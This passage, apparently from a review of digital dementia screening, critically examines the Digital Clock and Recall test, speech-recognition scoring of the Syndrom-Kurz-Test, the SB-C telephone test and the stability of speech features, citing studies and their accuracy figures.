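Scoring the clocks takes more steps. The tablet records the stylus's position and the time throughout the drawing. A neural network then labels the marks, for example as digits or the clock face, according to *Association of DNA methylation age acceleration with digital clock drawing test performance*, which describes an earlier version that used a digital pen. These labels let the software measure where each part of the clock is and how long the patient paused before drawing it. *Digital clock assessment in South Asian setting* (Jagannathan, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes four groups of measurements.

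| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Drawing efficiency | Speed and smoothness of strokes relative to the size of the drawing |
| Information processing | Pauses between strokes, time spent planning |
| Motor skills | Maximum pen speed, coordination when lifting the pen |
| Spatial reasoning | Shape of the clock face, placement of numbers and hands |

A weighted formula combines these measurements into a clock score from 0 to 100. A score below 60 earns no points, 60 to 74 earns one, and 75 or more earns two. Adding the number of recalled words gives the DCR total. The company treats 4 or 5 as showing no sign of impairment, 2 or 3 as borderline, and 0 or 1 as likely impairment. If borderline counts as positive, any total below 4 is positive. Patients with a clock score below 60 are then positive even if they remember every word, and those scoring 60 to 74 are positive if they forget any.

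### One clock, two scores

Suppose a man remembers two of the three words. His clock has all twelve numbers in order, but he has squeezed the last five together. He stops for six seconds before adding the hands, then points them correctly at the 11 and the 2.

Under the Mini-Cog's rules the clock is normal. He gets two points for it and two for the words, so his total is 4, which passes at either cut-off. He may lose marks under the DCR's formula for the cramped numbers and the pause. If his clock score is 58, he gets no points for the clock and his total is 2, which is borderline. If it is 76, he gets both points and passes.

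The Mini-Cog can also penalise a clock more heavily than the DCR does. Someone who draws a neat clock quickly but points a hand at the 10, because they heard the word "ten", loses both clock points on the Mini-Cog. In the DCR, the position of the hand is only one of many measurements.

The DCR therefore scores clocks consistently, but by different rules from the Mini-Cog's. Even an examiner who followed the Mini-Cog's instructions perfectly would score some clocks differently from the DCR.

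### How well two neuropsychologists agreed

*Digital Clock and Recall* (Gomes-Osman, Borson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sets of rules on the same drawings. The 828 participants came from Bio-Hermes, a study of blood and digital tests for Alzheimer's disease. The study team had classed 364 as unimpaired, 274 as having MCI and 190 as having dementia probably due to Alzheimer's.

Two neuropsychologists, each with more than 30 years' practice, scored the recall and the finished tablet drawings by the Mini-Cog's rules, without knowing any participant's classification. No participant took the paper test. The design is good for comparing scoring methods, but it provides weaker evidence of how the DCR would compare with a Mini-Cog given on paper, with its printed circle and repeated instructions.

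The neuropsychologists' scores overlapped for 508 participants. The pass rates in the table come from their average clock scores.

| Item | Agreement | ICC | First rater passed | Second rater passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 93.2% | 0.94 | – | – |
| Command clock | 89.5% | 0.76 | 67.5% | 75.5% |
| Copied clock | 91.2% | 0.41 | 87.5% | 96.0% |

The copied clock's ICC of 0.41 is low for the same reason as the κ for the clock contour in AVERT. Nearly everyone passed, so the neuropsychologists would have agreed on 84.5% of copies by chance. The copied clock is also not part of the Mini-Cog.

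Disagreement over the command clock matters more. The second neuropsychologist passed eight percentage points more of these clocks, and the two raters disagreed on about one in ten. The Mini-Cog gives a clock either 0 or 2 points out of a total of 5, so when the raters disagree, a patient who remembered two words could score 2 or 4. At both cut-offs, 2 is a positive result and 4 is negative. The DCR removes this source of variation because its software applies one formula to every clock.

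### Fewer missed cases, more false alarms

At a cut-off of 4, the DCR missed 47 of the 464 people with MCI or dementia, and the Mini-Cog missed 87. Three of the people the DCR missed had dementia, compared with 18 of those the Mini-Cog missed. The DCR detected 44 of the people the Mini-Cog missed, while the Mini-Cog detected four of those the DCR missed.

Variability between raters cannot explain the Mini-Cog's extra misses, because this comparison used only the second neuropsychologist's marks. Gomes-Osman and colleagues nevertheless attribute the misses partly to it. The DCR's recall scores were similar to the neuropsychologist's, so the gap must come mainly from the rules for scoring the clock. The second neuropsychologist was more lenient than the first, which would tend to increase the Mini-Cog's misses, although the researchers report that using the first one's marks made no meaningful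 difference.

The paper also counts false alarms. Its text gives the counts below for "scores below 3", but a figure caption gives the same counts for a threshold of 4. The counts fit a cut-off of 3, and the caption must be wrong about the impaired people. If the DCR missed 47 of the 464 impaired people at a cut-off of 4, it flagged 417 of them, but the caption gives 357. The Mini-Cog likewise flagged 377, but the caption gives 291.

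| | DCR | Mini-Cog rules |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people flagged, of 464 | 357 | 291 |
| Unimpaired people flagged, of 364 | 171 | 110 |
| Sensitivity | 76.9% | 62.7% |
| Specificity | 53.0% | 69.8% |
| Sensitivity plus specificity | 130.0% | 132.5% |

The last row adds sensitivity and specificity, as a rough measure of how well a test separates the two groups at one cut-off. Flagging people at random gives 100%, and a perfect test gives 200%. The DCR's sensitivity was 14 percentage points higher than the Mini-Cog's, but its specificity was 17 points lower, so it did no better by this measure. The Mini-Cog's small lead could easily be chance. If the false alarms, unlike the other counts, do belong to a cut-off of 4, that lead widens, with sums of 142.9% for the DCR and 151.0% for the Mini-Cog.

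Using the same cut-off for both tests is also somewhat arbitrary, because a score of 3 is borderline on the DCR but a pass on the Mini-Cog (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2024, *Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination*). A clinic that wants to miss fewer impaired people can raise the Mini-Cog's cut-off from 3 to 4. The test then detects 377 of them, more than the DCR does at a cut-off of 3. A fairer comparison would set the cut-offs so that both tests flagged the same share of healthy people, and then see which detected more of the impaired ones.

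A test gives more false alarms when fewer of the people taking it are impaired, and more than half of the Bio-Hermes participants in this comparison were impaired. If 200 of a practice's 1,000 older patients were impaired and both tests performed as in the table, the DCR would flag 154 of the impaired patients and 376 of the others, while the Mini-Cog would flag 125 and 242. Using the DCR instead of the Mini-Cog would find 29 more impaired people but mean follow-up for 134 more healthy ones, and the PPV would fall from 34% to 29%. The DCR's normal cut-off of 4 would give at least as many false alarms, and probably more.

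This could be a reasonable trade if follow-up is cheap and early treatment helps. But the DCR's higher sensitivity is not by itself evidence that timing the pen reveals impairment a clinician would miss, since any test finds more impaired people if it flags more people. Gomes-Osman and colleagues accept that specificity may matter more than sensitivity in ordinary care, and call for tests in more varied groups of patients.

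### Whether the pen trace adds information

A comparison with the MMSE gives the DCR somewhat better support. Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues used data from 706 Bio-Hermes participants to train models to separate impaired from unimpaired people. They trained on a random 70% of the sample and tested on the rest, repeating this 200 times. The DCR model had a median AUC of 0.70, against 0.63 for the MMSE. Its sensitivity was 0.67 and its specificity 0.61, while the MMSE had 0.57 and 0.69. Sensitivity and specificity again add up to almost the same total for both tests, but the AUC, which was higher for the DCR, covers every possible cut-off.

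However, the DCR model used the detailed clock measurements and the recall score, while the MMSE model had only the MMSE total. A doctor who uses the DCR bases the result on a total from 0 to 5, and clock scores of 10 and 59 contribute equally to it. Converting the clock score into three bands may well discard useful information from the pen trace.

The same paper reports that 104 people passed the MMSE but had impaired memory on a longer word-list test, and that the DCR flagged 84 of them. This figure has the same weakness as the count of missed cases, because a test that flagged everybody would have caught all 104.

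### The choices behind the score

People chose the weights in the clock formula and the boundaries between its bands. Ciesla, Pobst and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating dementia risk in an African American population using the DCTclock*, explain how the boundaries were set for DCTclock, the DCR's clock test. The developers set the lower boundary, 60, at the score that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in an earlier study, and the upper boundary, 75, to match a score of 28 on the MMSE. The method for the lower boundary gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which a clinic worried mainly about missed cases might not want.

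The DCR's full mark for a clock therefore depends on the MMSE, a paper test that the DCR's developers criticise for subjective scoring. The MMSE also matters to them because some institutions require a score within a certain range before they will give patients the new drugs that remove amyloid. *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the DCR can predict MMSE scores.

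A few clocks still need a human marker. Of 1,891 DCR tests in Bio-Hermes, 4% had clocks too incomplete for the software to score. Gomes-Osman and colleagues left incomplete clocks out of their comparison, but a clinic can't leave out patients who can't finish a clock, and they may be among the most impaired.

The reference standard also depends partly on judgement. Bio-Hermes accepted a recent diagnosis of MCI or Alzheimer's dementia from medical records. Without one, the study team relied on the MMSE, the delayed part of the word-list test and reports of memory loss. They also asked whether, "in the investigator's judgment", the person's daily functioning had declined. Jannati, Thompson and colleagues, in the supplement to *Concurrent Detection of Cognitive Impairment and Amyloid Positivity*, warn that comparing the MMSE or the word-list test with this classification gives biased results,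 because both tests helped to create it.

The DCR and the Mini-Cog both include word recall, so both share any advantage that comes from a standard based largely on memory. That standard may undervalue their clock drawing, because a person who remembers words well but plans poorly could draw a bad clock and still count as unimpaired. In their comparison with the MMSE, Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues used fixed rules that included a timed test of switching between numbers and letters, and put 71 of the 706 participants in a group with impairment outside memory. Some of the DCR's false alarms may therefore be real problems that the Bio-Hermes classification missed, but probably not most of them, since specificity was still only 0.61 under the broader rules.

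The people who ran the direct comparison had a stake in its result. Twelve of its thirteen authors are founders or employees of Linus Health with shares or share options. The other, Soo Borson, led the development of the Mini-Cog and sits on the company's scientific council. The paper does report the false alarms, so readers can check its main conclusion.

### Repeat tests and other populations

Patients draw the clock differently from one test to the next. *Reliability of tablet-based Digital Clock Drawing Task (DCTclock) for Automated Detection*, another company study, by Higgins and Helbig, reports test–retest correlations of 0.8 in a mixed group and 0.7 among unimpaired people. The software identified the parts of a clock correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the variation in scores probably comes from the patients.

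Clock scores rose by an average of 9.8 points when people repeated the test after a week, but by only 0.5 points after three weeks. The middle band is only 15 points wide. A patient who scored 66 one week and 76 the next would gain a point on the DCR, perhaps just from practice. Clinics would do better to wait several weeks before repeating the test.

Jagannathan and colleagues, none of whom lists an affiliation with Linus Health, tried the clock test on 303 adults aged 50 or over in Delhi and Chennai. The reference standard was the paper Mini-Cog, which classed 51 people as impaired. The clock score had an AUC of 0.669. Both tests are short and they measure partly different things, so they are likely to disagree often, and the study can't show which was right when they did.

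The scores are more worrying. The median was about 47 for men and 46 for women, so more than half of the participants would earn no points for the clock under the American bands. Those participants would all screen positive on the full DCR at a cut-off of 4, however well they did on recall. Only two of the 303 participants had reported a memory problem or took medicine for one. The clock-score cut-off that best matched the Mini-Cog was about 38.

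The median clock score rose with education, from 19 among people who had not gone beyond high school to 44 among those with a college education and 59 among graduates. Adjusting the cut-off for education might help, but someone would have to decide how, as with the norms for the MoCA. Jagannathan and colleagues did find that the tablet test produced a score more often than the paper one. The software could not score 0.7% of the tablet tests, whereas 15.5% of participants declined or were unable to draw the Mini-Cog's clock on paper.

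There is still little evidence on false alarms from ordinary American practice. Hammers, Schulman and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* that 72% of 114 patients with a positive DCR in Indiana clinics also scored below 26 on the MoCA, but no patients cleared by the DCR took the MoCA.

### Predicting amyloid

A brain scan for amyloid provides a check that doesn't depend on how anyone marks a memory test. In the published version of their study of 930 Bio-Hermes participants, Jannati, Thompson and colleagues (2025) trained one DCR model to detect impairment (AUC 0.83) and another to predict the scan result (AUC 0.81). The MMSE's AUC for predicting amyloid was 0.70. A blood test for p-tau217, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, was better than the DCR at predicting amyloid (0.89) but worse at detecting impairment (0.70).

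These models also used features of the voice recordings and the person's age, so the results don't apply to the ordinary 0–5 score. In the supplement to the earlier version, the DCR model identified 55% of the amyloid-positive people in the unimpaired group, and about half of the people it flagged in that group had a negative scan, which makes it too inaccurate to replace a blood test or a scan. Combining the DCR with p-tau217 gave an AUC of 0.91, only slightly better than the published figure for p-tau217 alone.

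Estes (2026), who works for the maker of Cognivue, a rival computerised test, objects to the study's comparisons in *Clarifying comparative claims in digital cognitive assessment*. Estes points out that Cognivue scores already allow for age, but the study adjusted for age again when it modelled them. Estes sensibly suggests comparing the overall scores that clinicians receive, which would also improve the comparison between the DCR and the MMSE.

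Other research supports the idea that how people draw reflects Alzheimer's disease. *Effectiveness of digital screening tools in detecting cognitive impairment among community-dwelling elderly* measured p-tau217 in 100 people in northern China who took a different drawing test. The time the pen spent in the air and the pause after drawing the clock face both had correlations above 0.3 with p-tau217. Fu, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated amyloid‐ß and tau burden is associated with accelerated cognitive decline*, link amyloid and tau, the other main protein in Alzheimer's disease, to faster decline on the DCR's clock test, though two of the test's developers co-wrote the paper.

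However, amyloid is a poor stand-in for impairment. In Gomes-Osman and colleagues' sample, 22% of the unimpaired people had a positive scan, and only 43% of the impaired people did. A pause in drawing could therefore predict amyloid well without being good evidence that a patient's thinking has declined.

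## Marking spoken tests from recordings: the Syndrom-Kurz-Test and the SB-C telephone score

The Digital Clock and Recall transcribes only three remembered words. Marking a whole spoken test from a recording is harder, because patients also talk to the examiner, correct themselves and sometimes answer without speaking. Researchers in Nuremberg have studied these problems in a German test, the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT). In their studies, an examiner gave the test in person and software marked the recording afterwards. A commercial score called SB-C can work without an examiner, because a computer phones the person, gives the instructions and marks the answers.

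### The Syndrom-Kurz-Test

The SKT takes 10 to 15 minutes and has nine subtests, each limited to 60 seconds. The table follows the description in *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (Braun, Förstel and colleagues, 2022).

| Subtest | Task | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name 12 pictured objects | Seconds taken |
| 2 | Recall the objects immediately | Objects missed |
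| 3 | Read ten two-digit numbers aloud | Seconds taken |
| 4 | Put the numbers in order by hand | Seconds taken |
| 5 | Put the numbers back by hand | Seconds taken |
| 6 | Count one symbol among many others | Seconds taken |
| 7 | Read a row of two letters, saying "A" for B and "B" for A | Seconds taken |
| 8 | Recall the objects again later | Objects missed |
| 9 | Pick out the 12 objects among 48 pictures | Objects missed |

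A higher score is worse. Norms for the patient's age and approximate IQ convert each raw score into 0 to 3 points, so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 4 or less indicates no impairment, 5 to 8 indicates MCI, and 9 or more indicates dementia, which is divided into four grades of severity.

The examiner intervenes during the test as well as timing it. In the timed subtests, the examiner points out mistakes, and the time the patient takes to correct them counts. An examiner who is slow to notice a misread number lengthens the patient's time, and software that marks the recording will include the delay. In the recall subtests, if a patient names an object that wasn't in the pictures, the examiner asks whether they are sure. A confirmed error is noted but does not affect the score.

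### From a recording to a score

The software uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn the recording into text. For the memory subtests, it counts how many of the 12 objects are missing from the text. It accepts synonyms from a list, and whoever writes the list decides once, for all patients, whether "jug" counts as a correct answer for a picture of a pitcher. For the timed subtests, the software finds the last word that fits the task, such as the last of the ten numbers, and uses its position in the recording to work out how long the patient took. It then applies the norms and adds up the points. It cannot mark subtests 4 and 5, which patients do with their hands.

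Braun and colleagues first tried this on 30 patients at a Nuremberg memory clinic, all with MCI or dementia. They ran the marking rules on both human-typed and automatic transcripts, which separates errors caused by the rules from those caused by speech recognition. With typed transcripts, the software's total correlated at 0.97 with the examiner's. With automatic transcripts the correlation was 0.81, rising to 0.89 when the software could also search the recogniser's next-best guesses for each word.

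These are high figures for a recogniser that got at most half of any patient's words right on its first guess. Most of its errors evidently fell on words that did not affect the score. A patient who says "and then, wait, there was the umbrella" gets the point if the recogniser identifies "umbrella".

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they agree. If the software had marked every patient two points more harshly than the examiner, the correlation would still be 1. The software was stricter than the examiners on some subtests because it had only the audio.

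### Pointing, and "There was no dog there"

In subtest 9, some patients pointed at the pictures without naming them, so the software found no words and counted the objects as missed. The examiners' marks were more lenient, so they seem to have given at least some of these patients credit.

The SKT manual requires patients to speak and does not accept pointing, so the software's marking was correct under the rules. It was correct only by accident, because the software cannot distinguish a patient who points to the umbrella from one who has forgotten it. The subtest is meant to measure recognition, and a patient who points to the correct picture has recognised it. An examiner who sees this can ask for the name, which satisfies the rule and gives the patient a fair chance.

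Other patients mentioned objects only to rule them out. *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There was no dog there". If a dog was among the 12 objects, a program that only searches for "dog" will credit the patient with recognising it.

Here the recording contains the necessary information, so better software could solve the problem. In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025) used an open language model, Qwen2.5, to remove objects that patients had denied seeing. This made no overall difference, as the correlation on this subtest stayed at 0.73, and the researchers called the model unreliable. Newer language models would probably do better. No language model can recover a gesture from a sound recording, but a camera or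 touchscreen could capture it.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The 2025 study covered 158 patients from the same clinic and used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Across the seven spoken subtests, the correlation between the software's scores and the examiners' was 0.77. When Braun and colleagues grouped the patients by SKT total, the correlation was 0.82 among the 46 with dementia, 0.78 among the 44 with MCI, and only 0.51 among the 68 with no impairment. The weak result in the unimpaired group matters a great deal because early screening depends on telling these patients from those with MCI.

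One reason is that people say less as their condition gets worse, so the recogniser has fewer words to get wrong. In this invented example, six patients try to recall the 12 objects. The software's only mistake is missing three of the nine objects Anna names, because she lists them quickly.

| Patient | Missed, according to the examiner | Missed, according to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (healthy) | 3 | 6 |
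| Bernd (healthy) | 4 | 4 |
| Clara (healthy) | 5 | 5 |
| Dieter (dementia) | 10 | 10 |
| Erika (dementia) | 11 | 11 |
| Franz (dementia) | 12 | 12 |

Franz recalls nothing, so the software cannot miss anything he says. The correlation across all six patients is high, at 0.95, mainly because the two groups are so far apart that almost any marking method would separate them. Among the three healthy patients it is −0.5, because the software ranks Anna last although she has the best memory of the three.

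The real recall subtests show a similar effect. Whisper's error rate was about the same in immediate recall (38%) and delayed recall (40%), but the correlation with the examiners' scores was 0.81 for immediate and 0.92 for delayed recall. Braun and colleagues attribute the higher correlation in delayed recall to patients remembering fewer objects after the delay.

The choice of default score can also favour one group. When the software found no valid number or letter in a timed subtest, it scored this as no answer and entered 60 seconds, the worst possible time. Suppose a woman with dementia struggles with the letters in subtest 7 for the full minute, and the examiner records 60 seconds. If the recogniser fails completely on her recording, the software also enters 60, so the two scores match despite the failure. If it also fails on the recording of a healthy man who read the same row in 20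 seconds, his score is 60 instead of 20.

Whisper had the most trouble with unimpaired patients on this subtest. They read the letters quickly and fluently, and Whisper repeated text when transcribing the unusual sequence. Patients with impairments paused more, which made their speech easier to recognise. The correlation was 0.18 for unimpaired patients, 0.76 for those with MCI and 0.75 for those with dementia.

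Speech recognition accounts for only part of the gap between groups. Correlations tend to be lower in any group whose scores are close together, and even with typed transcripts the correlation was 0.70 for unimpaired patients and 0.87 for those with dementia. But much of the gap was avoidable. When the researchers switched subtest 7 to a recogniser restricted to the expected responses, the correlation for unimpaired patients rose from 0.18 to 0.91. Their changes to the counting subtest helped the other two groups but barely changed the correlation for unimpaired patients, which went from 0.28 to 0.29.

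### Training software on the experts' marks

In 2026 the group used machine learning to try to correct the remaining errors, with the same number of patients. The table shows how well the larger of two Whisper models transcribed each subtest, and how closely the software's raw scores followed the experts' before and after correction.

| Subtest | Word error rate | Correlation before | Correlation after |
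|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Naming | 27.5% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 2 Immediate recall | 38.4% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 Reading numbers | 18.7% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6 Counting | 123.2% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 7 Letters | 77.0% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 Delayed recall | 42.5% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 9 Recognition | 31.5% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the patient said. It can exceed 100% because a speech recogniser can add any number of words. If a patient says ten words and the transcript contains all ten plus twelve added ones, the rate is 120%. Whisper tended to add words the patient hadn't said during long pauses, which are common in subtest 6 because some patients count silently.

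The correction program uses the score from the simple matching rules and Whisper's internal numerical description of the recording, which contains information about the sound that the transcript leaves out. The researchers trained the program to match the experts' scores on 80% of the patients, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this until every patient had been in a test group.

The correction helped most in the counting subtest, where transcription was worst, cutting the typical error from 8.1 seconds to 3.7. On four of the other subtests, the typical error fell a little but the correlation stayed the same or fell slightly, perhaps because the program corrected marks that were consistently too harsh or too lenient.

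However, the program also changes what the score means. Before correction, a memory score is a count of objects that a clinician can check against the recording. The corrected score is a prediction of what a Nuremberg expert would have written down, so it still contains the experts' judgement, in a form that is harder to inspect. If those experts accepted pointing, the program will learn to allow for it on average, but it cannot detect which picture a particular patient pointed to.

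Braun and colleagues also trained a program to predict the expert's total for the whole SKT from the seven spoken subtests alone. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the real totals, partly because those seven subtests make up most of the total. The result is still good, because the two missing subtests are among the most informative, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.76 with the total. The predictions may be less accurate for a patient whose hands and speech are affected differently, for example by arthritis.

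The typical error in the predicted total was about 1.7 points. The band for MCI is only four points wide, so an error of that size could move many patients near a boundary into a different category. These studies also can't show whether the SKT's categories were correct, because they treat the examiner's total as the truth and don't report how closely a second examiner would have agreed with it.

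### Counting animals and fruit

Animal naming, also part of the ten-minute iPad test, seems easy to automate because the usual score is the number of different animals named in a minute. Braun and colleagues (2022) used software to reduce each word to its basic form, look it up in a German dictionary database that groups words by meaning, keep the words classed as animals and delete repeats. The software's counts correlated with the expert's at 0.98 using typed transcripts and at 0.82 to 0.85 using automatic ones.

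The rule is consistent, but someone still had to choose it. For example, it gives separate points for "dog" and "poodle", and some examiners might not.

The same study shows that success on one spoken test does not carry over to others. The researchers also marked the spoken parts of the MMSE. With typed transcripts the correlation was 0.71, partly because the software could not mark every item. With automatic transcripts it was 0.07, or 0.35 when the software could search the recogniser's alternative guesses. Current speech recognisers would probably do much better.

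*Administration of Neuropsychological Tests Using Interactive Voice Response Technology in the Elderly* describes an older telephone system that scored people on naming fruit. Its scores correlated highly with a clinician's (0.89) but agreed poorly, with identical scores in only 41.1% of cases. The system missed 177 of the 1,716 words participants named. It failed to recognise 132 of these, for reasons such as accents, mumbling and coughing. The other 45 were fruits missing from its list, such as breadfruit and dragon fruit, which it always marked wrong but an examiner would have accepted.

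### Whose words the software misses

Speech recognition generally makes more errors with impaired speakers. In *Validation of a Remote and Fully Automated Story Recall Task*, the word error rate was 9% for unimpaired people and 13% for people with MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease. Illnesses that directly affect speech can cause far more errors. *A Semantic Relatedness Model for the Automatic Cluster Analysis* reports an error rate of 61.8% when people with Parkinson's disease took word-naming tests, and the rate was higher in those with more slurred speech.

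Impaired people do not necessarily lose the most points. The best evidence on this is *The Reliability and Clinical Validation of Automatically-Derived Verbal Memory Features* (Possemis, ter Huurne and colleagues, 2024). At a Dutch memory clinic, 138 people tried to learn a list of 15 words over five rounds, then recalled it again after 20 minutes. A clinician and a speech recognition system from the company ki:elements marked the same answers.

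The ICC between the two marks was 0.87 for the five rounds together and 0.94 for the later recall. These figures measure the reliability of the average of the two marks, much like the figures for the specialists who rated clocks by eye. For a single mark, the equivalent figures are about 0.77 for the five rounds and 0.89 for the later recall.

Over the five rounds, the software missed an average of seven words per person, and 38 in the worst case. That loss is large compared with the difference between the groups. By the software's own count, people with MCI or dementia recalled 13.5 fewer words than those with subjective cognitive decline, who feel that their memory is getting worse but score normally on tests. The software had particular trouble with people who spoke very quietly or listed words quickly without a pause. Agreement was lower for people without measurable impairment (0.77)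 than for those with MCI or dementia (0.88), probably because the unimpaired group recalled more words, and faster.

Fast, fluent recall is a sign of a good memory, so the errors tend to make healthy people look worse than they are. In a screening programme this would cause false alarms. Asking people to speak slowly and leave gaps might help, but Possemis and colleagues note that it could disrupt how people remember the list.

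The software also failed to identify intrusions, which are words a patient recalls that were never on the list. Intrusions can be an early sign of decline. An examiner can write them down, but a program that searches only for the 15 correct words discards them.

There is less evidence about dialect and accent. Some of the Nuremberg patients spoke strong dialect, but all the patients wore face masks because of the pandemic, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. When they left out the nine patients whose speech the recogniser handled worst, the correlation for the SKT total rose from 0.89 to 0.94. A clinic could exclude such patients from automatic scoring only by sending them to a human examiner.

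*Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults* found that Apple's speech recogniser and a human transcriber produced different transcripts of recall and word-naming tasks, but that the differences were too small to have a practical effect on the cognitive assessment.

### SB-C: a test by telephone

SB-C, short for "speech biomarker for cognition", also comes from ki:elements. A computer system phones the person, confirms their consent and gives every instruction from the same script. The person learns a list of words and names animals for a minute. Software then transcribes the answers and calculates 70 features, including the number of words, the pauses between them, how much the person improves from one round to the next, and whether they name related animals together. It uses these features to score memory, executive function (planning and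 mental control) and processing speed, then combines the three scores into one overall score.

Nobody gives or marks the test during the call, so an examiner's manner or leniency cannot affect the result. The judgement lies in how the company chose and weighted the features. The broad design is public, but König, Tröger and colleagues state in *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (2026) that the company cannot disclose the full method. An outside clinician therefore cannot look up the reason for an SB-C score the way they can for a lost point on the MoCA cube. Four of the paper's authors work for ki:elements.

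It is also unclear how much the extra features add. In the Dutch study, the software's word counts and the recognition score separated people with MCI or dementia from the others with an AUC of 0.76. Adding age raised the AUC to 0.79, and adding the other features raised it only to 0.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing SB-C with paper tests

*Associations between remote speech‐based and paper‐and‐pencil cognitive assessments* (Porta‐Mas, Sánchez‐Benavides and colleagues, 2025) compared SB-C with paper tests in 91 people with subjective cognitive decline in Barcelona.

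| SB-C score | Paper measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Overall cognition | 0.57 |
| Executive function | Executive function | 0.56 |
| Executive function | Language | 0.64 |
| Memory | Memory | 0.22 |
| Processing speed | Attention | 0.26 |

The overall correlation is moderate, which is reasonable for two different tests in a group with little impairment. But the correlation between the two memory scores is only 0.22, so they share about 5% of their variation, even though learning a word list is a standard memory test. The executive function score also correlated slightly more with language than with executive function, so these separate scores may not measure quite what their names suggest.

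Porta‐Mas and colleagues suggest that the speech features may capture information that paper tests miss. That is possible, but speech recognition errors and differences in how people performed on the two occasions would also produce low correlations. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure independent of both tests, such as a biomarker or a later diagnosis.

### Comparing SB-C with diagnoses and biomarkers

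König and colleagues tested SB-C on 736 people from studies in Spain, Scotland, Germany and Sweden. It separated impaired from unimpaired people with an AUC of 0.70 in the German studies and 0.82 in the Swedish one. The diagnoses that defined impairment involved judgement. In Sweden, a dementia specialist and a neuropsychologist discussed each case and diagnosed MCI from the overall clinical picture, without a strict test threshold.

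Spinal fluid provides a reference standard that depends less on a clinician's opinion. The researchers used samples from people with MCI or subjective cognitive decline to test whether SB-C could predict abnormal levels of amyloid and of p-tau181, a form of the protein tau. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Amyloid | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.69 (0.54–0.83) | 0.82 (0.70–0.94) |
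| Scotland | 0.56 (0.34–0.74) | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) |
| Sweden | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 0.82 (0.77–0.88) |

The Scottish result for amyloid is compatible with chance, which would give 0.5. The Swedish results are clearly better than chance, but they may partly reflect general cognitive impairment. People with MCI in that study had lower SB-C scores than those with only subjective decline, and they were also more likely to have abnormal levels of both proteins. A test that detected MCI but nothing specific to Alzheimer's disease would therefore predict the biomarkers to some extent.

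The accuracy of a fixed cut-off also varied between places. The researchers chose a cut-off for amyloid using the Scottish data and applied it unchanged elsewhere, which is a stricter test than choosing a new one for each group. In Sweden it flagged 74% of the people with abnormal amyloid and cleared 64% of the others. In Barcelona it flagged only 50% and cleared 77%. The models' predicted risks also did not reliably match the observed rates, and König and colleagues say that the results should not be seen as evidence for a risk prediction tool ready for clinical use.

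SB-C did best in the Swedish study, the only one where people took the test on an app in a clinic, with a clinician there to help, instead of by phone. König and colleagues think this more controlled setting may have contributed. The Swedish study also included people with dementia, who are easier to tell from healthy people, so the effect of the clinician's support remains uncertain. There is still good reason to expect an effect, because an automated call cannot reliably detect whether someone has misheard the instructions, is half asleep or has a television on in the background, any of which could lower the score.

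The analysis excluded people whose recordings were incomplete or unusable, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these people may have been more severely impaired. Telephone tests also miss people who decline the call. In *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment*, only 68 participants completed an optional SB-C call, and several older adults declined because they were unfamiliar with automated phone systems or distrusted them. An examiner might have persuaded some of them to take part.

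### Whether speech scores are stable

Even with perfect transcription, a speech score is of limited use if it varies greatly from week to week. Studies of other speech tests suggest that a score's stability depends heavily on what the software measures. In *Using Digital Speech Assessments to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Impairment*, people took the same assessment twice, a month apart. The test–retest correlation was 0.83 for a score based on word-finding difficulty, 0.69 for the amount of information conveyed, 0.53 for grammatical complexity and 0.38 for coherence.

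van den Berg, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, examined 11 features of the sound itself. Fifty unimpaired Dutch adults used a tablet at home to describe pictures and answer questions about their lives. They did this on five days, and again two to three weeks later. Depending on the feature, the task and the number of recordings, the ICC between the two periods ranged from −0.06 to 0.97.

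With one recording from each period, only voice pitch reached 0.75, the level the researchers counted as good. Pitch depends largely on anatomy, so its stability is unsurprising and does not make it a good measure of cognition. Pauses are more plausible signs of memory or word-finding problems, but they were less stable. Average pause length reached 0.75 only when the researchers averaged five recordings and participants described a new picture each day.

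Averaging works because a person's good and bad days partly cancel out, as do changes in background noise and distance from the microphone. But it requires people to keep taking the test. Of the 50 participants, 45 completed at least four of the first five days, but only 37 completed all five. The participants were unimpaired and used to smartphones or tablets, so patients with memory problems would probably complete fewer days.

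## A conversation with a virtual interviewer: CognoSpeak

SB-C mainly uses tasks with countable answers, such as recalling a list of words. CognoSpeak, an online test from the University of Sheffield, also asks open questions, such as what the person did at the weekend. An animated interviewer asks the questions on a computer or tablet, and software then classifies the person as impaired or healthy. The idea came from studies of how patients talk to their doctors.

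### Conversation analysis in the memory clinic

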